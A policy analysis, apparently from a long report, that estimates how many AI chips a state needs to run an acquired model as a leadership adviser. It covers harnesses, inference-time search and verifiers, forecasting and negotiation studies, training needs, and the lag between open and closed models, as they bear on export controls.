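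| Share of documents that K3 reads | Documents a day | H200s, reading only | H200s, with 500 tokens written per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no filter | 1 billion | 8,100 | 17,000 |
| 10% | 100 million | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 10 million | 290 | 380 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 220 | 230 |

Once K3 reads only 1 percent of the documents, the small model that filters them uses most of the chips. Ordinary programs, which need no AI chips, could reduce the number of chips further by first discarding duplicates, advertising and messages from known automatic senders. If they removed nine documents in ten, the small model would need only about 21 H200s.

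The filter will also discard some documents that matter. Suppose one document in a million is important, so that 1,000 arrive each day. A filter that catches 90 percent of them loses 100 a day, and nobody will know which. Sorting web pages by subject is also easier than spotting an arms deal in a message that seems to be about a wedding. Some documents are important only in combination, such as three routine shipping notices that together reveal a troop movement, and a filter that scores each document separately will tend to miss them.

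A state with more chips can set its filter to let more documents through, or use a larger model as the filter. This gives it a more complete picture of a rival, even if it uses no more chips to answer the leader's questions. How much the advice improves depends on what is in the documents that the filter would otherwise have discarded.

Labels also save work later. With Essential AI's labels, a researcher who wants pages on chemistry can write a query in under 15 minutes, without running a model over the whole collection again. An intelligence service could label each message once by sender, place and subject, and search the labels whenever a minister asks a question. But if the answer depends on something that nobody labeled, a model has to go through the archive again, and processing a year's documents would take the 210 chips another year.

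### The software around the weights

Running a model as an adviser requires a program, which engineers call a harness, that controls what information the model receives at each step, what it keeps from earlier steps and which tools it can use. The model's weights do not include this program, so a state that steals the weights may have to rebuild the harness.

The choice of harness can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 percent with one that used features designed by OpenAI. The second harness kept the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories to fit its context window.

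Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At the highest setting, the model scored 98.6 percent with the better harness and 62.7 percent with the other. At the low setting, it scored 98.0 and 17.5 percent. With the better harness, the model did almost as well when it reasoned very little as when it reasoned at length.

A good harness can also reduce the number of chips needed. In games that Astra solved both with and without OpenAI's features, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with them. If the reduction were similar in the council's investigations, the council could manage with about half as many chips.

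Other developers have reported similar jumps. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Strands Agents project claims that its free harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. That figure comes from the project itself, but if it is right, a rival could download much of what it needs.

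The harness made less difference in coding tests. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 67.5 percent on one test with its own harness and 67.3 percent with a simple public one. On another, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot's. A coding agent can reopen the files that contain its work, whereas a model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to remember what it learned about the rules. An adviser that follows a crisis for weeks would also need to remember what it learned, so its harness probably matters more than a coding agent's.

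Rebuilding a harness is mainly engineering work. ARC Prize has published testing code that documents both of its harnesses, and Moonshot explains in K3's instructions that the operator must send the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request. A thief who took a closed model's weights would have no such instructions and might first have to work out how the parts of the network fit together. But if he ran Astra's weights on his own chips, he could save all of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from paying customers.

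## Does more computing for search produce better advice?

Two states running the same weights in the same harness could still get unequal advice if one used a thousand times as much computing on each question. If the extra computing made the advice much better, chip controls could still leave a rival with the weaker adviser. Extra computing helps a great deal in mathematics and board games, where a program can check a proof or determine who won. In forecasting, improvement has levelled off at a scale that a small deployment can reach. In one test of negotiation, more reasoning led to faster deals but did not significantly change how the two sides divided the gains.

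### Four ways to use more computing

The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, though the leader then has to wait longer too.

A second way is repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times and a person or program selects one answer. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The attempts can run in parallel, so a state with enough chips can get a hundred answers almost as quickly as one.

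Tree search suits plans that depend on what an opponent does. The model lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own next moves, and works back from the final positions to find the best first move. With five options at each step, looking six steps ahead means examining 5⁶ = 15,625 positions, and looking ten steps ahead means examining 9.8 million. In OpenAI's example, a planner who sees ten steps ahead traps one who sees six. The first planner would therefore need 625 times as much computing as the second. A state with 1,300 chips could look less than three steps further ahead than a state with sixteen. Good programs look further by dropping unpromising branches early, but they may drop the branch that contains the trap.

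Finally, several agents can divide a question between them or argue about it. One might study a rival's speeches while another plays the rival's foreign minister. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent for repeated games that lists five strategies before each message and picks one based on how the opponent has behaved so far.

### Finding the right answer and recognising it

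Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

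A thousand attempts of 20,000 tokens each come to 20 million tokens, as much as the desk uses in a day. Sixteen H200s would generate them in about half an hour at the speed estimated earlier. So if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, even a small deployment could almost certainly produce at least one right answer.

The leader still needs someone to find the right answer among the thousand. If staff pick one at random, it will be right 1 percent of the time, the same as if the model had answered only once. They could take the most common answer instead, but this fails when the model tends towards a particular mistake. If 30 percent of attempts give the right answer and 40 percent give the same wrong one, more attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer will be the most common. This method also doesn't work for negotiating positions, because no two of a thousand drafts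 will match.

Engineers call a test that reliably tells a good answer from a bad one a verifier. Most tests are less reliable than that. Suppose a test passes every right answer but also passes a fraction f of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

If p is 1 percent and f is 5 percent, an answer that passes is right 17 percent of the time. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is right. If a better test lowers f to 0.1 percent, an answer that passes is right 91 percent of the time.

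Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this limit in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short exercises and kept those that passed the exercises' standard tests. They then used a larger set of hidden tests to check which of these solutions worked. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models.

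Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm. The best number was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. The formula above shows why. If a bad plan does four times as much harm as a good plan does good, a government should act only on plans that are more than 80 percent likely to be good, but a plan that has passed the 5 percent test has only a 17 percent chance of being good. The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the limit on useful attempts would apply to a newer model if its tests let enough bad answers through.

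### When a program can check the answer

Mathematicians have a nearly perfect verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none.

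Astra's attempts could in fact cost up to about $550 each, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. Astra also settled a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. They then ran many more attempts with larger budgets. Across all of these, Astra settled five conjectures for over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Spending was eleven times as high for two and a half times as many solutions, though some of the money went on settling the same conjectures again.

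The formula for repeated attempts fits the results for only some of the conjectures. Astra settled two conjectures every time it tried, and two others in one attempt out of three. With a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 70 percent of the time. But 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. If the average chance of success had been as high as 2 percent, there would have been only about a 3 percent chance of that many failures in a row. For most of these conjectures, a state would probably need hundreds of attempts or a better model.

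By 29 October, people and AI systems inside and outside Epoch AI had settled 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026). Many of these solutions came at once, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. The page doesn't list their costs, so the jump could reflect a better model, more computing or both.

Even in mathematics, it can take a lot of work to put an answer in a form that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean. Nobody has a comparable language for writing down a negotiating position and proving that it will work.

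### How relative computing decides a board game

A state may care less about how good its adviser is than about whether that adviser is better than its opponent's. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how relative computing affects who wins at Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. He trained about 200 programs by having them play against themselves, then had each pair of saved versions play 1,024 games. Over the range where strength rose steeply with training computing, a program trained with about twice as much computing as its opponent won two games in three.

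This result concerns training, but Jones also varied how many positions a finished program examined before each move. As the search grew, the program's strength rose little at first, then steeply, then levelled off. Ten times the training computing could replace about fifteen times the search. In the steep range, ten times the training was worth 500 points on the Elo scale that chess players use. If fifteen times the search is worth the same, each doubling of search is worth about 128 points. A player with that lead wins about 68 percent of games, so doubling the search would also win about two games in three.

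Jones noticed that a very simple game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability

n ÷ (n + m).

A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two games in three, one with ten times as many wins 91 percent, and one with a hundred times as many wins 99 percent. Jones thinks the match may be a coincidence. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rises as a power of training computing, over at least part of the range, in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers.

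In the random-number game, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio between the players' numbers of draws. A player with ten million draws beats one with a million as often as a player with a hundred beats one with ten, though by a much smaller margin. Diminishing returns would therefore not protect the weaker side in a contest where the smallest margin decides everything. Some military contests may come close to that. In most negotiations, though, a slightly better position leads to a slightly better deal, and both sides can gain. In Hex, more computing also stops helping once a program matches perfect play, as the best programs did on a nine-by-nine board.

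### Forecasting world events

Researchers can score forecasts once the events have happened. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had AI agents forecast 330 events from January to March 2026 while a simulation released real news articles to them day by day. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, with 25 percent of its top answers correct. The questions offered no list of choices, so an agent had to come up with the possible outcomes itself.

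Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings. Accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting, "high", and the highest setting did not improve it further. At the highest setting, the model used 12.4 million tokens for all 330 events, about as many as six of the council's investigations. Sixteen H200s could process that many tokens in an afternoon, even at a tenth of the estimated speed for written tokens.

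Using computing to look for evidence helped more. The day before each event, GPT 5.5 was right 31 percent of the time if it could search the news without limit, about twice its accuracy with the results of a single search. Its final accuracy in the simulation was 25 percent when it received new articles during the three months and 18 percent when it did not. A team of three identical agents, using an older DeepSeek model, did about as well as a single agent. The three could see their combined forecast and drifted towards it, although the scoring rewarded them for differing from it.

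*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated sampling on 1,587 questions. Combining ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 cut its Brier score by 6.6 percent. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

Many more runs would add little. The expected error of an average of k forecasts is

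shared error + random error ÷ k,

so ten runs already remove nine-tenths of the random error. If ten runs cut the score by 6.6 percent, an unlimited number would cut it by about 7.3 percent. The rest of the error comes from whatever all the runs get wrong together, such as a false assumption about a government's plans.

Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement, 9.3 percent, by training a small model to compare forecasts for related questions and correct contradictions between them. It is a contradiction, for example, to give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least five points than by at least one. This method also runs the forecaster several times, so the gain came from how they combined the runs. When they withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the small model, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent.

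Combining different models has a similar limit. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that, on 4,974 questions, the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095 and a pool of models had a score of 0.087. An external forecast scored 0.076, better than either. Adding the models to that forecast improved it by only about 3 percent. For an adviser, access to a good outside source may help more than running ten more models.

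### Negotiation and Diplomacy

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) comes closest to testing the objection in bargaining. In 720 simulated supply-chain negotiations, GPT-5.2 reasoned at a low, medium or high setting. More reasoning shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. The share of possible gains that the two sides achieved, after a penalty for delay, rose from 71 to 79 percent, with most of the improvement between low and medium. The division of the gains did not change significantly. But if both negotiators had the same setting in each run, any advantage from more reasoning could have cancelled out, and the result would be weak evidence about a state that uses more computing power than its opponent.

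Other experiments suggest that the models lack a negotiating skill that longer reasoning may not supply. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that learned what the other side wanted could describe it accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They conceded what the other side valued without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Requiring them to state what they wanted for each concession did not make the final agreements more efficient. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with human negotiators and found that more capable models did not negotiate better.

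Good methods can also replace a lot of computing. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a program with fixed rules in a contest of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. It used no language model while playing, so it needed no computing for inference, and it came 26th of 71. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, *SAGE* (2026) reports matching a rival agent with about a tenth of the tokens. A state with few chips could copy such methods, but so could its opponent, and 25 entrants still placed above the program with fixed rules.

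The board game Diplomacy is a closer model of statecraft. Seven players make and break alliances while competing for territory in Europe. Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022, combined a language model with a search for moves that hold up well against the other players' likely moves. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a newer agent against Cicero with and without this search, but leaves the search out of most comparisons because it takes so much time and computing. A language model with 24 billion parameters, however, can finish a full game for about a dollar, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). At that price, researchers could give one player ten times its rivals' computing over hundreds of games and see how often it wins.

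### Searching against an imagined opponent

A Hex program learns who won as soon as a game ends, and one graphics card could run about a thousand of Jones's test games a second. A government can't replay a crisis, and the real opponent doesn't reveal its position. More reasoning only partly makes up for missing facts. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions in an experiment with a small OpenAI model. Longer reasoning reduced the model's losses by 10.9 percentage points when it drew conclusions but by only 3.0 when it gathered evidence, although it used more tokens for gathering.

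*RevengeBench* (2026) measures how much it helps to know a hidden fact, in this case an opponent's code. Models wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent over five rounds. Every model won most often when it had the code, less often with an imperfect reconstruction of it, and least often with neither. Stronger models made up some of the difference in later rounds by trial and error, which a state negotiating a ceasefire can't do. Good intelligence about the other side could therefore help an adviser more than additional chips would.

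To search, the adviser has to simulate the other side, and so far language models have been doubtful stand-ins for governments. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds and then diverged. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned about how to defeat an adversary.

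Other researchers have found the opposite fault. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a war game in which five models played eight countries for a simulated fortnight, and all five were prone to escalate suddenly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a comparison in which models were more aggressive than national security experts and failed to account for differences between opponents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to study theories of war and does not claim that the models behave like real leaders.

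A simulated rival can make bold demands look safe if it is too cooperative, or every concession look necessary if it is too aggressive. Search makes this worse because it looks for the plans that score best, and some score well only because the simulation is wrong about them.

A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose the quality of plans varies like people's heights, in a bell curve, and the judge's errors do too. The adviser chooses the highest-scoring plan of k. If the best of k plans would on average be mₖ standard deviations above the mean, and the judge's errors are s times as large as the real differences between plans, the chosen plan will on average be

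mₖ ÷ √(1 + s²)

standard deviations above the mean. A plan one standard deviation above the mean is better than about 84 percent of plans.

| Plans compared | Perfect judge | Errors as large as the differences | Errors three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A state with a perfect judge does better choosing from ten plans than a state with the worst of these judges does choosing from ten thousand. More search helps with every judge, but each tenfold increase helps less than the last. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the simulation wrongly models a rival as unwilling to fight, every plan that relies on this will score too high, and a larger search could lead to a worse choice.

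The models in the forecasting and negotiation experiments are also older than Astra. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from its highest reasoning setting in forecasting, and it settled none of the Erdős conjectures either. A newer model might gain more from extra computing in forecasting too.

### The argument for stronger controls

Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND explained why longer reasoning raises the demand for chips in a ChinaTalk interview from around the end of 2024, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. If a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, its chips are busy ten times as long and can't serve anyone else. The host, Jordan Schneider, concluded that this "makes the case for export controls even stronger", and Heim replied, "Exactly." Chris Miller, author of the book *Chip War*, was more tentative, asking whether the case for controls was starting to depend on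 a country's productivity rather than particular military uses.

Heim said it depends, and most of his examples concern whole economies. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and might serve one million users instead of ten million. He said a developer with ten times as much computing as a competitor has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees. But a head of government makes a limited number of decisions, and the experiments with teams of agents give little reason to expect that ten times as many AI employees would make each decision ten times better.

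In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that rapid growth in the computing used to answer questions would lower the importance of securing weights against theft. He revised the article that October to say that this growth would "somewhat" lower that importance.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would happen if developers stopped training larger models and instead used 100 times as much computing per answer. Someone who stole a model would avoid the cost of training it but still have to pay for every answer, so theft would be much less attractive to anyone who wanted to serve many users. Ord excepts thieves who want high performance on a small number of tasks, such as finding out how to obtain biological weapons. They could afford 100 times the computing for each task,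 and could do more with an older model than before. A state that wants an AI adviser is much more like these thieves than like those serving many users, because it also needs high performance on a small number of tasks.

Ord also expects users who can pay for more computing to get better answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted this with Coca-Cola, which is the same for a president as for anyone else. But he writes that extra computing helps most where people can check the solution objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. He says it also helps with tasks that take people a long time or need methodical reasoning, which would include much of an adviser's work. The gains often level off after computing has increased by a few factors of ten.

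Some of the benefit of search may also end up in a model's weights. A developer can run a model at great length, keep the best answers and train the next model to produce similar ones directly. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used its o1 model this way to train o3. A rival that stole the newer weights would get that benefit without running the search itself.

Leaders can absorb only so much advice, which is one reply to Schneider and Heim. This limits the number of questions more than the computing spent on each, since a minister reads the chosen plan and not the thousand rejected ones. But if no program can judge the plans, people have to. Twenty staff spending ten minutes on each plan could compare about 1,000 in a working day. If each plan took 2 million tokens to prepare, the total would match the council workload, which 61 chips can serve. A larger search has to rely on a model's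 judgement, and the table above shows how much harm its errors can do.

### How much search is out of reach?

The next table shows how much search different numbers of chips could support at the estimated speed, including reading. The last column divides the work equally among the desk's 1,000 daily questions, at 20,000 tokens per attempt. China's figures use the 955,000 H100-equivalents that export controls can't take away.

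| Chips used for search | Agents running all day | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed state, 16 | 120 | 27 |
| Embargoed state, 64 | 490 | 110 |
| China, 1 percent of its chips | 73,000 | 16,000 |
| China, 10 percent | 730,000 | 160,000 |
| China, all | 7.3 million | 1.6 million |

An embargoed state with two servers could reserve them for the ten most important questions of the day instead of dividing them equally among all 1,000. Each of the ten could then have about 2,700 attempts, which is already in the range where Ord expects gains to level off. An opponent that ran the full search workload would have 81 times as much computing. If both sides spread their attempts over all 1,000 questions and had a perfect judge, the opponent's chosen plan would be about 1.5 standard deviations better. If the judge's errors were three times as large as the real differences between plans,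 the advantage would be less than 0.5 standard deviations.

China could run a search with at most about 7 million agents on chips that export controls can't reach, and the practical limit is lower because companies need most of those chips. The United States could exceed China's limit with a million H200s, fewer than a quarter of the number of AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2025.

If the United States used that many and China used a tenth of its own, the ratio would be about ten to one. In a contest like Hex, the United States would win about ten games in eleven. If the adviser instead had to choose among plans using the worst judge in the earlier table, ten times as many attempts would improve the chosen plan by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

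## What can chip controls still slow once a rival has the weights?

Chip controls can slow a rival's training of its own next model, the research behind that model, and the use of AI across its economy and armed forces. They do little to delay a better AI adviser for its leaders as long as it can keep acquiring new weights within a few months. If it loses that access, it has to use its own chips to catch up, so a chip shortage matters much more.

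### How acquired weights age

A copied model does not improve on its own after the state acquires it. Its training data also stops at a fixed date, but staff can make up for that by supplying recent documents with each question. Fine-tuning and a better harness can improve its performance, but they probably can't make it as good as the leading country's next model, which may plan further ahead or make fewer mistakes.

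Suppose the leading country releases a better adviser every six months, and its rival acquires each one d months after its release. On average the rival is d ÷ 6 generations behind.

| Delay d | What the rival's leaders use | Generations behind, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The previous model for three months after each release, then the newest one for three | 0.5 |
| 6 months | Always the previous model | 1 |
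| 12 months | Always the model before the previous one | 2 |

A rival with a three-month delay has the same adviser as its opponent half the time. It could try to put off a negotiation until it has caught up, but it can't postpone a crisis. A rival that starts with the same model as its opponent and never acquires another will be four generations behind after two years.

The pace at which the leading country releases new advisers matters as much as the rival's delay in copying them. If the leading country used its larger stock of chips to release an adviser every three months instead of every six, a rival with a six-month delay would be two generations behind instead of one. Chips could therefore widen the gap even if the rival copied each model as quickly as before.

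### Training the next model

The length of a training run is its total computation divided by the speed of the cluster. If K3 took 6,000 H200s three months, as estimated earlier, a successor that needed ten times the computation would take three months on 60,000 H200s or nine months on 20,000. The developer could also train a smaller model and finish on time, but it would probably be worse.

About 60,000 H200s would take up only 6 percent or so of the computing power that controls can't take away from China, so it could find enough for one important training run. Heim and Huang made the general point in ChinaTalk in January 2025 that controls affect a whole ecosystem of companies more easily than a single training run. They expected controls to hurt Chinese developers much more if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips each.

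Slower chips make large runs harder still. Heim's RAND article *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The larger cluster would use more electricity, and dividing the work among its chips would be harder.

### Experiments and training data

AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend most of their computing on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Suppose a team wants to test 100 ideas, each of which takes 1,000 chips for a week. With 10,000 chips it finishes in ten weeks, and with 1,000 it needs nearly two years. A team with fewer chips has to guess which ideas to drop. It can test them on small models instead, but some improvements show their full value only in large ones.

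A rival can skip some experiments by learning what worked elsewhere. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a company that immediately learned the whole method might need three months to train its own version, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime.

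Developers also use chips to run models that write training data, and they keep only the best answers. If one answer in ten passes a test, the developer must generate a trillion tokens to keep 100 billion. At the speed estimated earlier for K3, that would take 1,000 H200s about 18 days and an embargoed state's sixteen H200s about three years.

Distillation gets around this shortage because the other company's chips generate the text, so chip export controls don't restrict this kind of copying. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

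### AI systems that do research

A developer can also have AI agents propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments. Ten thousand agents running on K3 would use about 1,300 H200s, as in the search workload, but if each agent kept one experiment running on eight chips, the experiments would need another 80,000 chips. An embargoed state could not get nearly that many, and China would have to take them from other work.

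In *Ban the H20*, a guest article in ChinaTalk, Somala argues that a small lead in this kind of research can compound, because better agents find designs that make the next agents better. If extra chips let the leading country do research twice as fast as its rival, it would make as much progress in one year as the rival makes in two.

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was speeding up AI research by a noticeable amount at most, but expected the effect to grow over the next few years. A rival that acquires the resulting weights benefits from the speedup without doing the research. But when progress is faster, the same six-month delay leaves the rival with a much weaker model than its opponent's.

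### Serving an economy or an army

In the RAND article, Heim mainly argues that a country's total computing capacity matters more than its best single model. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make it in large numbers or try many variations. With more chips, a country can also use more of what he calls AI employees for drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Heim puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one, but his chart shows the United States with 77 percent of computing capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one.

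Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also proposes computing power as the main measure of competition between the United States and China. It estimates 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China.

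Mass use takes far more computing power than advice does. The desk workload is a million tokens per person per day. At the speeds estimated earlier, and counting the chips for reading, providing this to a million soldiers would take about 30,000 H200s. Providing it to 100 million office workers would take about 3 million, slightly more than all the computing power that ChinaTalk counts as available to China, including chips rented abroad. China could equip its armed forces this way, but it could not serve that many office workers even if it stopped training models.

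Companies that run short of computing power have to turn customers away, raise prices or accept slower service. Moonshot turned customers away after releasing K3. An Asia Society commentary reports that Zhipu AI capped new daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the previous number, and that DeepSeek's service regularly slows down or fails. It also reports that Chinese AI executives identify computing power as the one bottleneck limiting their ability to compete abroad.

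Chinese developers' public statements are consistent with this. Zhipu AI's co-founder, Tang Jie, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier estimated that his company needed four times as much computing power for comparable results. He blamed the embargo on advanced chips, saying in remarks that Heim and Huang quote, "Our problem has never been funding." Zhipu AI's decision to limit sign-ups is better evidence than these statements, because limiting sign-ups costs a company money, while executives who want more chips have a motive to stress the shortage.

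These shortages limit how much AI a rival can run. Heim and Huang accept that a lack of chips could seriously hinder mass surveillance but matters less for "single-user applications". An adviser to a head of government is much closer to a single-user application.

### The argument over the H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 was about whether a chip that is poor at training still deserves strict control. In spring 2025 Nvidia was about to ship more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to stop the order.

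IFP estimated that the H20 runs models 20 percent faster than the H100. It argued that running models had become part of building them, because developers now use inference to generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Nvidia also couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so each H20 made for China used factory capacity that could have supplied an American buyer.

All of this concerns large numbers of chips. IFP estimates that a Chinese data centre could hold about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer under US rules, and K3 fits on 24 of them. IFP also suggested controlling chips by memory speed, which matters more to a small adviser than arithmetic speed. BIS adopted a memory-speed limit in January 2026, but it is well above the speeds of both the H20 and the H200.

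Somala also wanted the H20 banned soon. He expected controls to take one to two years to have their full effect, and longer for inference, because old chips stay useful for running models after they are too slow for training. He estimated that a chip one generation old has 60 to 70 percent of a new chip's inference performance. SemiAnalysis's later tests suggest that this is too high for large linked systems, since the GB200 produced tokens at less than a seventh of the H100's cost. But an old chip still runs a model as fast as it did when new, so a later ban would not weaken an adviser already running.

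Somala also warned that efficiency could make up for a shortage of chips. A country with a fifteenth of its rival's chips and thirty times the efficiency would produce twice as much output as its rival. He pointed to DeepSeek's R1, which he said cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. But such comparisons depend heavily on what companies charge. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, cites analysts who suspect that DeepSeek's profit margins are thin. American companies can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and apply them to many more chips.

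### How long is the gap?

By most estimates so far, rivals' models are less than a year behind, which suggests that chip shortages have not held them back severely.

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, British cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
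| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was no better. It counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the lag six months. Epoch AI also compared countries on the same index and found the seven-month average.

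The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. It says the results don't allow conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure of six to seven months, but it uses different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

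A single release can give a misleading impression of how far behind a rival is. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents K3, which appeared ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 had done well on other kinds of test, but it did significantly worse than the newest leading models in the joint British and American hacking test, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

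The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting may lower the scores.

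For a state that waits for open releases, Epoch AI's lag also differs from the delay d, because the lag is the time since the leader was last no better than the follower is now, while the delay is the time until the follower has what the leader has today. In the six-monthly example, a rival with a seven-month delay gets each model one month after its successor comes out and has it as its best model for six months. Epoch AI's method would give that rival an average lag of four months. Real developers release models more often, which brings the two numbers closer together.

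*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026), estimates both gaps for K3. The backward-looking gap was four to five months. If the trend continues, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in about March 2027, 11 months later. That forecast also depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

### Why the lag does not measure the controls

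Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how long the gap would be without them. A short gap could mean that the controls have failed, or that China would otherwise have caught up.

The gap also depends on money and on which models developers choose to release. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' lack of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the open-weight lag would grow even though the company had lost no chips.

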